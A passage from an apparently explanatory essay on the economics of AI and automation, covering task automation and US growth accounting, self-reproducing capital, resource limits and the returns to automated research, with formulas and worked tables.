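Jones and Tonetti use a richer version of this model to work out how much automation has contributed to growth in the United States. They use official data on output, hours, capital and incomes in private business from 1950 to 2023. TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year over this period. They calculate from output per unit of labour and labour's share of income that the effective productivity of labour (N, together with any improvement in the workers themselves) grew by 2.3 per cent a year. The effective productivity of capital fell by 1.0 per cent a year. Although machines improved over those seven decades, the model predicts such a fall when automation spreads capital over more tasks.

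They need x to work out how much of the 2.3 per cent came from automation, but no statistical agency records x. They therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list, for each industry, at least 100 tasks that were essential both in 1950 and today and that a person could do in principle. The tool then estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from about 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, so x averaged 1.7 per cent a year.

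With σ = 0.3, automation contributed 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points a year, slightly more than the total of 2.3. That leaves at most −0.1 points for all other progress, including people getting better at their tasks. The −0.1 is an upper limit because Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks used at least as much labour as the average human task. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as arithmetic, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

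The claim that people haven't improved at all is more plausible than it may seem, because the official data already count better education separately. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be than one in 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer, and the answer is probably not much.

If people barely improved, machines must account for nearly all TFP growth. Capital earned about 35 per cent of income, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to produce the observed TFP growth. The gap was at least 3 points in each of the five industries studied and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing. Even there, x averaged 4.2 per cent a year, well below the 6.7 per cent the whole economy would need for 10 per cent growth.

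In this accounting, replacing a person with a machine adds nothing to growth by itself. Firms switch when the two cost the same, so they save nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine quickly improves. Automation's share of growth can be anything from zero to nearly all of it, depending on whether one counts that later improvement as automation or as better machines. According to a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti in February 2026, the share is around half.

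The estimate that 87 per cent of TFP growth would have disappeared comes from a hypothetical economy in which automation stopped in 1950. The machines of 1950 keep improving, but the tasks they do become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, compared with an actual share of 42 per cent in 2023. Cost disease then removes nearly all the benefit of better machines. The estimate assumes that engineers would have improved the machines just as quickly with no new tasks to use them on, which seems unlikely.

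The results change a good deal with the assumptions:

| US private business, 1950–2023 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, x halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's own improvement plus other progress, at most (% a year) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead over people, at least (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost without new automation, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | No figure given |

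A loss of 134 per cent means that TFP would have fallen. The σ = 0.5 column is hard to accept, because it implies that people and everything else became less productive by 0.9 per cent a year for 73 years. Either σ is lower than 0.5 or ChatGPT's dates make automation look faster than it was. If automation was half as fast as the dates imply, machines' lead over people almost disappears.

So the conclusion depends heavily on a language model's judgement, and the March 2026 draft does not yet test how much the model's answers vary across repeated runs. The instructions for the car industry even refer to "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task, presumably left over from the agriculture version. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti put machines' lead at 5 points or more and the lost growth at "essentially all". The idea that growth needed a steady supply of newly automated tasks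 is plausible and fits the falling productivity of capital, but the percentages are still provisional.

Another problem is that the task lists include only tasks that existed in 1950, so they miss new human work such as web development and data science. If automation removes 3 per cent of human tasks in a year while new ones add 2 per cent, the human set shrinks by only 1 per cent, and the lists would overstate x. Jones and Tonetti reply that most new work is a new procedure for an old task. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. This argument fits farming well but web development less well, unless the old task is defined as broadly as "communicate with customers".

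New tasks could delay an acceleration for a long time. Trammell and Korinek warn that anyone who extrapolates from today's tasks may badly underestimate how far away full automation is. But they argue that new work cannot protect human labour indefinitely, because people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, and a machine that matched all of them could do new tasks too. The exceptions would be jobs in which customers want a human, such as childcare, sport or religious services.

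### Three long-run cases

What happens to growth in the long run depends on whether people keep some essential tasks for good. Jones and Tonetti distinguish three possibilities.

If machines can never do some of the tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, perhaps 0.5 per cent a year. Before then, output could rise enormously. Suppose people keep doing tasks that account for 5 per cent of all costs, while machines become infinitely productive at everything else. At σ = 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if the freed workers and machines stay idle, and about 72-fold if all of them can move to the remaining tasks. Spread over half a century, a 72-fold rise is nearly 9 per cent growth a year, which people at the time would struggle to distinguish from a permanent acceleration.

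*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* explores this case by modifying Tom Davidson's 2023 model, in which AI can do more tasks as developers train it with more computing power. The modified model permanently caps the share of tasks AI can do.

| Most tasks AI can ever do | Peak growth of world output | How long growth stays above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | Indefinitely |
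| 95% | 71% | About 47 years |
| 80% | 44% | About 14 years |
| 60% | 23% | About 10 years |
| 40% | 12% | About 5 years |
| 20% | 6% | Never reaches 10% |

The peaks and durations depend on Davidson's assumptions about computing power. AI also speeds up research in his model, so automating production does not by itself account for growth of 71 per cent. The numbers are less informative than the pattern, which is that extraordinary growth lasts longer when the ceiling is higher. It still lasts almost five decades with a ceiling of 95 per cent, compared with about five years with a ceiling of 40 per cent.

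Physical work is an obvious candidate for work that machines can't do. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives an example in which physical tasks need ten million times as much computation as mental ones. Machines take over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. This 92-year wait assumes that computing power grows by about 22 per cent a year. According to Trammell and Korinek, the capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has recently doubled about every ten months, and at that pace the wait would be about 22 years. Bara's numbers are therefore mainly useful for showing that even a ten-million-fold gap only delays automation, unless some task is impossible for machines or computing power stops growing.

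Some tasks that stay human may also be inessential to growth. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. In Restrepo's model, the economy automates all the bottleneck work and output then grows with computing power, even if people keep some of the supplementary work. Live theatre, for example, could stay entirely human without slowing the production of steel or medicines. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post, makes a similar argument and predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at every task that growth requires. On this view, σ stops mattering for human labour, and the remaining weak links are things like energy. The prediction depends on general-purpose robots arriving within a few years, but the post supports it mostly with benchmark trends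 in mental work.

The human share of tasks might also shrink towards zero without ever reaching it. Aghion and colleagues get steady growth in this case, but Jones and Tonetti find that it can also produce explosive growth. The growth rate is constant if x stays constant, but it rises if more output leads to more research and more research to faster automation, because x then rises too. Models also differ on what happens to incomes. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, labour keeps two-thirds of income. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where firms automate tasks as they accumulate data, production comes to depend entirely on capital in the limit if tasks are complements.

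It may be a long time before anyone can tell from growth figures which of the three cases applies. When Jones and Tonetti simulate a future that continues past trends, the paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years.

### Machines that build machines

If machines can do every task, including making and repairing other machines, the economy no longer needs people in order to expand. Today a second excavator is of little use without a second driver, so each extra machine adds less than the last. Trammell and Korinek show that this limit disappears under full automation. Twice as many machines make twice as much output, including twice as many new machines. Capital then reproduces itself, and its stock grows at the rate

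growth = s × m − d

where s is the share of output that the economy invests, m is the value that a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year without human help, and d is the fraction of machines that wears out.

Jones and Tonetti assume that investment is 20 per cent of output and that 5 per cent of the machine stock wears out each year. If m were 1, meaning that machines could produce their own value in a year, growth would be 15 per cent a year. If m were 2, it would be 35 per cent. The growth rate keeps rising as long as m does, although output stays finite at every date. This requires a continuing source of better machines, but research need not be automated.

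But m could also be low. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital earns about 35 per cent of income and is worth about two and a half years of output, so a dollar of capital earns roughly 14 cents a year before wear. If machines became able to do everything but were only slightly cheaper than people, m would start near 0.14. Investing 20 per cent of output would then be too little to replace the machines that wore out, and investing all of it would give growth of 9 per cent. Trammell and Korinek exclude very low values of m and s when they predict a dramatic acceleration. This exclusion matters because full automation raises growth dramatically only if the machines are cheap as well as capable, or if people save far more than they do now.

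Full automation could arrive without a breakthrough in robotics. Trammell and Korinek note that wages rise as the economy grows, so a machine that can do a job at any fixed cost will eventually be cheaper than a person. If wages grew 2 per cent a year, a robot that costs ten times as much as a worker today would become competitive after about 116 years, or sooner if the technology improved.

Capital can start to reproduce itself in this way before machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), whose work Trammell and Korinek summarise, study what happens when automation outpaces investment. Suppose machines could do 90 per cent of tasks as well as people. For machines to take over all of those tasks profitably, the economy would need nine of them for every worker. If it had only five, people would still do some of the work that machines could do, and each new machine would free a worker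 for the tasks that only people can do. An extra machine would then be worth as much as an extra person, and the economy could add machines without running into a shortage of labour. If automation stays ahead of investment permanently, growth follows the same path as under full automation.

The formula with x/(1−σ) stops applying at that point. It holds only when machines are plentiful and labour is scarce, so that growth depends on how quickly firms can free workers from their remaining tasks. Once machines are the scarce input, growth depends on how quickly the economy can build them, and automating tasks faster does not raise growth.

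### Land, energy and materials

Machines need space, power and raw materials, whose supply does not automatically grow with the number of machines. Trammell and Korinek first consider a moderate version of this problem, in which σ between resources and everything else equals one. If resources are fixed and have a share R of income, growth under full automation settles at g/R, where g is the rate of general technological progress. Growth no longer accelerates forever, but if R is 5 per cent it reaches 20 times g, so technological progress of 1.2 per cent a year would eventually support growth of 24 per cent a year. With the low values of m and s above, the economy would take many decades to reach that rate.

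The 5 per cent is an upper estimate. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources earn less than that share of income and that the share is not noticeably rising, and they conclude that resources are unlikely to impose a hard limit on growth in the foreseeable future. But a small share today is weak evidence about a much larger economy. As in cost disease, but with land in place of labour, an input that is hard to replace can be cheap while it is plentiful and take most of the spending once everything else has become far more abundant.

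If σ between resources and machines is below one, a fixed supply of resources eventually stops growth. If resources start with a 5 per cent share, even unlimited machines could raise output at most 20-fold at σ = 0.5 and 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. An economy growing at 20 per cent a year would reach the first ceiling in about 16 years and the second in about 7. Aghion and colleagues add that intelligence may not help much with some of these limits. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly, partly because thermodynamics limits how much work they can get from heat.

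The supply of energy can grow, though. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it, and Trammell and Korinek argue that with enough energy, miners could extract scarce metals from ordinary rock. Companies would still have to build the solar panels, power lines and mines quickly enough to keep up. A 5,000-fold increase in energy use would take about 89 years at 10 per cent annual growth and about 47 years at 20 per cent.

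## What more research effort does to growth

Better machines, cheaper solar panels and new mining methods come from research. Most models of automated production take the pace of research as given, but AI could change it. Although AI does only some research tasks at present, it is simpler to start with the case in which it adds researchers that can do everything human researchers do.

### The idea production function

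In a model that Paul Romer published in 1990, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. Twice as many researchers would double growth permanently. But the number of researchers has risen enormously since the 1930s and growth has not risen with it, so economists now usually add two exponents:

growth of technology = c × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is the level of technology (which TFP measures), E is research effort and c is a constant. Economists call this relation the idea production function. Romer's model is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0.

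The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for research efforts that overlap or depend on each other. Two laboratories may pursue the same result, or one may need an answer that the other hasn't found yet. Research output is E^λ, where E is effort, so doubling output takes twice the effort if λ is 1 and four times the effort if λ is 0.5. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) roughly estimates that 100 times as much effort in a single year would produce only about a 30-fold speed-up, which implies a λ of about 0.74.

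The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, and each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. If β is 3, then once technology has doubled, the same research output produces only an eighth as much growth.

Growth stays constant only if E^λ rises just fast enough to offset the fall in A^(−β). A permanent 1 per cent rise in effort therefore eventually raises technology by λ/β per cent, and this ratio is r, the returns to research. If r is one third, doubling the number of researchers eventually makes technology 26 per cent better than it would have been.

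### Measuring the returns to research

The standard estimates of r come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with the progress it produced. For the American economy as a whole, the paper measured effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wage of college-educated men, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. Effective research effort rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technology kept advancing at much the same rate, according to the summary in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

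A 20-fold rise in research effort over 90 years is growth of about 3.4 per cent a year. When growth is steady, β/λ equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of technology. Jones and Tonetti put TFP growth in private business since 1950 at 1.2 per cent a year, which makes the ratio about 2.8. Bloom and colleagues calculate that β is about 3.1 if λ is 1, so r is about one third.

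The effect of research effort varies widely between fields. Computer chips are a famous example of ideas getting harder to find, because doubling their density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Yet chips improved so much faster than their research workforce grew that Trammell and Korinek estimate r for the industry at about 5, assuming it didn't borrow much from research elsewhere. In farming, Bloom and colleagues found that crop yields kept growing only because research effort expanded greatly. Clancy's essay in an OECD book supports this with better measures of agricultural technology. Those measures also show a slowdown that changes in climate or pests can't easily explain.

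### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Part of the apparent fall in research productivity may reflect a fall in researchers' average ability. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, point out that the share of Americans working in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people were already researchers, the newcomers lowered the average. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that average ability fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college.

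Nobody measured researchers' ability directly over that period, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from earnings. People who left research had been earning about 8 per cent less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less productive than those at its core. The spread of researchers' earnings also widened as the profession grew. The estimate depends on a model of how people choose careers and on the assumption that pay reflects ability.

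Ekerdt and Wu (2026) added more direct evidence in a July appendix. Scientists and engineers in a younger group of Americans had lower test scores than those in an older group, with no similar change among other workers. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s also received over 40 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of each patent. But Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the later inventors may simply have gained less from experience, because they had more to learn first.

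The average ability of researchers must stop falling once research no longer takes a growing share of the workforce, so the fall is a poor reason to expect permanently low returns. Correcting for it makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times higher, and Trammell and Korinek convert the result to an r of about 0.6.

More recently, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) questioned whether ideas have become harder to find at all. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, they followed the patents of all American private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 per cent more on research tended to get 2.6 per cent more patents, and by the mid-2010s it got 4.8 per cent more. The link between patents and growth also became stronger. A firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had 1.2 points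 more growth in sales per worker at the start of the period and 3.7 points more at the end.

The decline after the early 1990s was in the part of growth in sales per worker that all firms share and that patents, size and age don't explain. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now learn less from one another's ideas, perhaps because inventors have become better at keeping rivals out. Changes in regulation or competition could also have held growth down. If so, Bloom and colleagues' method attributes to research a slowdown that has other causes, and r is higher than one third.

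I would not discard the old estimate on this evidence, however.

Patents cover only some ideas, and unpatented ideas may be the ones getting harder to find. The results are also correlations within firms, so they don't show what extra research would cause. A constant number of patents per researcher is also compatible with a positive β. If each patent adds the same amount to a growing stock, the same number of patents each year adds a shrinking percentage to that stock, which corresponds to a β of 1 when λ is 1.

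The dispute is partly about what to measure. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five measures of research productivity in use, and they do not rise and fall together. For the whole economy, one third is still a reasonable central figure for r, and three fifths is a plausible higher one.

### A permanent jump in research output

Suppose β is 3.1 and research effort is rising just fast enough to keep technology growing at 1 per cent a year. Suppose also that, from some year onward, AI makes research output 2.25 times what it would have been without AI. If λ is 0.74, this takes about three times the research effort.

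Growth jumps to 2.25 per cent at once. But technology is soon ahead of its old path, so ideas are harder to find than they would have been. Let x be the level of technology divided by its level on the old path. Then

growth = 1% × 2.25 × x^(−3.1)

Growth is back to 1 per cent when x^3.1 reaches 2.25, which means x is about 1.30. Solving the equation gives x^3.1 = 2.25 − 1.25 × e^(−0.031t), where t is the number of years since the jump.

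| Years after the jump | Growth of technology (% a year) | Technology compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | Equal |
| 10 | 1.69 | 10% higher |
| 25 | 1.34 | 18% higher |
| 50 | 1.13 | 25% higher |
| 100 | 1.03 | 29% higher |
| Long run | 1.00 | 30% higher |

A permanent increase in research therefore has a level effect, meaning that it slowly raises the level of technology but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. In Romer's model, with β at 0, growth would have stayed at 2.25 per cent, and after a century technology would have been three and a half times as high as on its old path.

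The size of the gain depends on r. If r is three fifths and λ is 1, β is about 1.7. Growth is then still 1.6 per cent after 25 years, and technology ends up 63 per cent higher.

### When research effort grows with output

The jump in the example happens only once. The number of human researchers can't grow much faster than the population for long, but the number of machines can grow with the economy. If machines do all the research, better technology raises output, the extra output pays for more machines, and those machines improve technology further.

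Trammell and Korinek analyse this feedback when research is fully automated but production still needs people. Suppose technology improves by 1 per cent. Output rises by 1 per cent, and the number of machines doing research eventually rises by 1 per cent too. If r is one third, the extra machines eventually improve technology by another third of a per cent. That raises output again, which pays for more machines, and the cycle repeats. Each improvement is a third the size of the one before, so the total, including the first 1 per cent, is 1.5 per cent.

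The same multiplier applies to long-run growth. With human researchers, effort can grow only as fast as the population in the long run, at a rate n, and technology grows at r × n. With automated researchers, effort grows with the population and with technology itself, so

growth = r × (n + growth)

which gives growth = n × r/(1−r). If r is one third, automating research raises long-run growth from n/3 to n/2.

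| r | Long-run growth with human researchers, n = 1% | Long-run growth with automated researchers, n = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| 3/5 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1.2 | 1.2% | Explosive |

Both figures in the top row are well below the 2 per cent at which American incomes have grown since 1870. Research has supported faster growth because a rising share of the workforce has gone into it, which can't continue forever. Without AI, the model predicts an eventual slowdown, and automated research with an r of one third would only make the slowdown milder. If the population stopped growing, technology would still improve, but at a rate that fell towards zero in both cases.

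Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, using a model where both people and money go into research. Making research more efficient, or spending a larger share of output on it, raises the level of output but does not change the long-run growth rate. They also find that innovation can swing between fast and slow periods if existing knowledge makes discovery difficult enough and old knowledge becomes obsolete. They describe the numbers behind these cycles as a stress test of the theory, so the cycles are a possibility rather than a forecast.

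If r is above one, each round of the feedback is larger than the last, and growth is explosive even with a constant population. But it could take a long time to become fast. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, for example, r is 1.5. Starting from 2 per cent, growth would then take 100 years to reach 4 per cent, and the equations would give infinite output only after 200 years.

### How many virtual researchers could existing chips run?

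A sudden increase in research effort could matter more over the next few decades than the long-run rate. Trammell and Korinek start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. If the software needed 100 times as much computation as the brain, the chips could run only 100,000.

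With the capacity of those chips doubling every ten months, the 10 million would grow 64-fold in five more years. Adding the human researchers would bring total effort to about 65 times what people provide now. If r is one third, technology would eventually be about four times as advanced as on its old path.

Much of that gain could come early. Suppose the 65-fold increase arrived all at once, with λ at 0.74 and technology previously growing at 1 per cent a year. After 10 years, technology would be at about twice the level it would otherwise have reached, and after 30 years, three times. This is still a level effect, but it would add more than 7 percentage points a year to growth in the first decade. The calculation assumes that every chip works on research and that the virtual researchers never wait for laboratories, materials or test results. Relaxing either assumption would make the gain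 smaller or slower.

Spending on chips has room to grow, since information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2 per cent of American GDP. Trammell and Korinek add that a temporary burst of research might have permanent effects if it led to machines that could also automate production.

### Research that has to happen in sequence

Some economists explain the long record of steady growth by proposing that extra researchers add little, because much research has to be done in sequence. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however many scientists there are, and the next trial may depend on its results. These theories don't assume that ideas get harder to find.

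Growth then rises with research effort, but only up to a ceiling. If the ceiling were 2 per cent a year and today's researchers already achieved 1.8, even unlimited effort would add 0.2 percentage points. Unlike the gain in the earlier example, the extra growth would not fade.

The historical data fit this theory too. Trammell and Korinek note that Bloom and colleagues could estimate only r, the ratio of λ to β, so both might be large or both very small. Their size matters a great deal in the short run. Suppose research effort triples in an economy whose technology was growing at 1 per cent. With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology is 15 per cent above its old path after ten years. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.9, it is only 4 per cent above. In both cases r is one third and the gain eventually reaches 44 per cent.

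AI might also raise the ceiling by making each step quicker. A faster computer shortens a simulation, for example, but not a five-year trial. Whether growth could then accelerate depends on how much each advance in technology shortens later steps. Trammell and Korinek say that today we can only speculate about this.

### Profits that end sooner

Another group of theories attributes the limit to what firms earn from research. A company that invents a better product profits from it until a rival improves on it. If AI helps every company innovate faster, each invention earns money for a shorter time. A product that brings in $10 million a year is worth developing for $60 million if it stays ahead for ten years, but not if it stays ahead for five. Firms therefore cut back on research until innovations arrive slowly enough to be worth the cost.

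Many of these models treat capital as the only input to research, as if machines did all of it, yet they don't predict explosive growth. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which AI could slow growth or end it. In their example, innovation has two stages, and AI speeds up only one. Faster progress in that stage shortens the time over which firms can profit from the stage that still needs people, so they invest less in human research.

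Competition can also change the kind of research firms do. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that invent by combining existing ideas, where combinations of very different ideas are riskier but more valuable. AI makes these combinations easier to find, so firms at first pursue more distant ones. Under some conditions, once AI does a large enough share of research tasks, the threat from rivals outweighs this effect and firms turn to small, safe improvements. Growth may then keep rising because innovations come more often, or it may rise and then fall.

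These results come from theory and simulation, and they apply best to research that firms do for profit. Governments and universities also pay for research, and if private investment fell, a government could spend more itself or give inventors longer protection. The theories give good reason to doubt that cheaper research must lead to proportionately more of it, but weaker reason to expect growth to stop.

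### Could AI change the returns themselves?

All the estimates of r are based on human researchers, and AI researchers might differ in ways that raise it. Human effort comes in separate brains that exchange information slowly. Trammell and Korinek suggest that extra computing power could instead go into larger, better-connected systems, which would reduce overlap and raise λ. They compare this to taking people who were each confined to a separate farm and letting them gather in cities and laboratories.

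AI might also lower β. Ideas may get harder to find partly because there are more possible combinations than one person can consider, and a large model could consider more of them. Developers can also add AI researchers by copying their most capable model, so the researchers' average ability need not fall as their number grows. That would justify using Ekerdt and Wu's r of three fifths, which is still below the threshold for explosive growth. Estimates of r for chips and software are above one, but those fields are a small part of the economy.

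Other differences would lower r. Researchers who all use similar AI tools may pursue similar ideas, which would increase overlap. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 per cent with AI adoption. But they also cite evidence that basic research on proteins whose shapes had been unknown increased after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes.

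Research may also depend on what people learn by making and using things. Engineers improve an aircraft partly by studying how it performs in service, and adding virtual engineers would not produce more flights to study. Trammell and Korinek point out that if discovery needs this kind of information, the input that limits research may grow only as fast as the economy, even while computing power grows much faster.

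## When AI does only some of the tasks in research

Today's AI does only part of a researcher's work, although it is a useful simplification to imagine virtual researchers that can do all of it. To develop a cancer drug, for example, a team has to find the mutation behind the disease, work out the shape of the protein involved, find a compound that disrupts it, and test the compound in cells, animals and patients. AI has become very good at predicting the protein's shape, but that does not shorten the trial in patients.

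Benjamin Jones models the partial automation of research with the constant-elasticity formula that economists use for production. He replaces production tasks with research tasks, so the formula gives the rate of progress instead of output. Machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and σ, which here is the elasticity of substitution among research tasks.

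### Better machines for the same tasks

Jones considers a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines at given prices. If the machines become slightly better at the tasks they already do, Hulten's rule, applied to research, implies that progress speeds up in proportion to the machines' share of the laboratory's costs. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones sets the machines' share at one-third. A 10 per cent improvement in the machines then makes progress about 3 per cent faster.

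Larger improvements bring in σ. Let s be the machines' share of costs and k the factor by which they improve. The rate of progress rises by a factor of

[ (1−s) + s × k^(−(1−σ)) ]^(−1/(1−σ))

The expression in brackets, raised to the power 1/(1−σ), is the new cost of a given amount of research as a fraction of the old cost. Human tasks contribute 1−s, as before, while the contribution of machine tasks shrinks as k grows. If the machines become infinitely good, only the human part is left, and the factor is

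(1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

The same formula gave the gain from automating production when the freed workers move to other tasks. With s at one-third and σ at 0.5, the formula gives 1.5 squared, so perfect machines would make research 2.25 times as fast. Jones said "Bottlenecks kill infinities" in *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, meaning that the tasks machines can't do limit the gain, however good the machines are at the others.

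Free machine work accounts for a factor of 1.5. The other factor of 1.5 comes from hiring 50% more researchers with the money the laboratory no longer spends on machines.

One laboratory can do that hiring easily, but if every laboratory tried to hire 50 per cent more researchers, they would run out of trained people and bid up wages. Jones treats wages as given because research is such a small part of the economy. For the economy as a whole, though, the factor would be closer to 1.5 until more people had trained as researchers.

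One-third is also a high estimate of AI's share, because much of the money spent on machines pays for buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, s falls to one-sixth, and infinitely capable AI makes progress 1.44 times as fast. Jones also leaves out the overlap between research efforts, which is the same as setting λ to 1. If λ is 0.74, the speedup falls from 2.25 to 1.8 when s is one-third, and from 1.44 to 1.3 when s is one-sixth.

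### Breadth and capability

AI can also take over tasks that people do now. If people keep a fraction h of their present research tasks and machines are perfect at everything else, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1/(h × (1−s)))^(1/(1−σ))

If AI automates 25 per cent of human research tasks, h is 0.75 and the ceiling is 4. If it automates 90 per cent, the ceiling is 225.

Jones calculates the gain from imperfect machines by assuming that machines already do half of all research tasks. If that half takes a third of research spending, machines must already be four times as cost-effective as people at σ = 0.5. The table applies his formula and assumes that machines are as good at the newly automated tasks as at the old ones.

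| Human research tasks AI takes over | Machines as good as now | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

Research becomes 9 times as fast if perfect machines take over half of the human tasks, and 9.6 times as fast if machines only ten times better than today's take over 80 per cent of them. Jones calls a tenfold acceleration transformative. To reach it, even perfect AI would have to take over at least about 53 per cent of human research tasks. If AI took over 60 per cent, it would need to be roughly 100 times better than now, and if it took over 80 per cent, roughly 10 times better.

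Breadth matters so much because tasks that are already cheap account for very little of the cost of research, so making them cheaper still saves almost nothing. Automating an expensive human task saves much more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI researchers working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Jones calculates that even this would fall short of a tenfold acceleration if more than half of what researchers do can't be done on a computer.

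But automating every research task isn't enough either. In the first column of results, machines take over all the tasks without getting any better, and progress is only 2.25 times as fast. If machines were barely cheaper than people, full automation would add almost nothing.

In Jones's model, a laboratory can buy as much machine work as its budget allows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead fixes the number of computers, so each newly automated task takes computing power from those already automated. Suppose the computers can do three times as much research work as the human staff. Automating more tasks then stops raising output once machines do three-quarters of the tasks, at which point research output is four times what the staff could produce alone. Raising output further would require more computers or AI that does more with each one.

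Deciding which tasks AI has really taken over can be hard, because one mistake may ruin a whole project. Jones points out that an AI that scores 98 per cent on an exam has done very well, but a rocket that is 98 per cent right may not fly. If AI does each step of a 100-step project correctly 98 per cent of the time, it finishes the project without a mistake only 13 per cent of the time. Somebody has to check the work, and unless AI can do that reliably, checking becomes a new human task.

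Researchers can measure breadth directly by listing the tasks in a piece of research and testing AI on each. Jones's example is PaperBench, a 2025 test that divided the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system could do 21 per cent of them. That score is now old, but the method would work in other fields if someone listed their tasks.

### Why the acceleration fades

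All these factors describe how much faster research goes at first. To find out what happens later, Aghion and colleagues put automation into the idea production function. Using the same M and N as in their model of production, research effort is

E = [ (M·K)^((σ−1)/σ) + (N·S)^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is the number of machines and S the number of human researchers. A growing economy adds machines faster than it adds researchers. With σ below one the exponent on M·K is negative, so that term shrinks towards zero as machines multiply, leaving

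E ≈ N × S

N depends only on σ and the share of research tasks that machines do. If that share stays fixed, N is constant, and research effort can grow no faster than the number of human researchers. In the earlier example, where σ is 0.5 and the automated share rises from half to three-quarters, N quadruples. Research effort eventually quadruples too, and then grows at its old rate. If r is one third, technology ends up 59 per cent above its old path.

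Even a very large acceleration fades in this way. Suppose technology is growing by 1 per cent a year, λ is 1 and β is 3.1, and AI suddenly makes research ten times as productive. Growth jumps to 10 per cent, then falls to 7.8 per cent after one year, 2.9 per cent after ten years and 1.7 per cent after 25 years. In the long run, technology is about 2.1 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, which is a large gain, but growth returns to 1 per cent a year. An acceleration that meets Jones's definition of transformative could therefore mostly fade within a decade.

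Research effort can keep growing faster than the number of researchers if AI keeps taking over more tasks. Let x now be the fraction of the remaining human research tasks that AI takes over each year, and n the growth rate of the number of researchers. As in production, N then grows at x/(1−σ), so in the long run

growth of technology = r × (n + x/(1−σ))

With r at one third, σ at 0.5 and n at 1 per cent, technology grows by 2 per cent a year if x is 2.5 per cent. For 10 per cent growth, x must be 14.5 per cent, which means automating half of the remaining human research tasks about every five years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly argues that tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent research on AI itself from accelerating if automation advances quickly enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how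 much they will hold research back.

If σ were exactly one, a single rise in the share of automated tasks would permanently raise growth, as it would in production. If σ were above one, accumulating machines would produce explosive growth under fairly general conditions, even if AI took over no further tasks. Aghion and colleagues see this as a reason to assume a lower value, since laboratories have been accumulating equipment for centuries and growth has not exploded.

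### How well one research task can replace another

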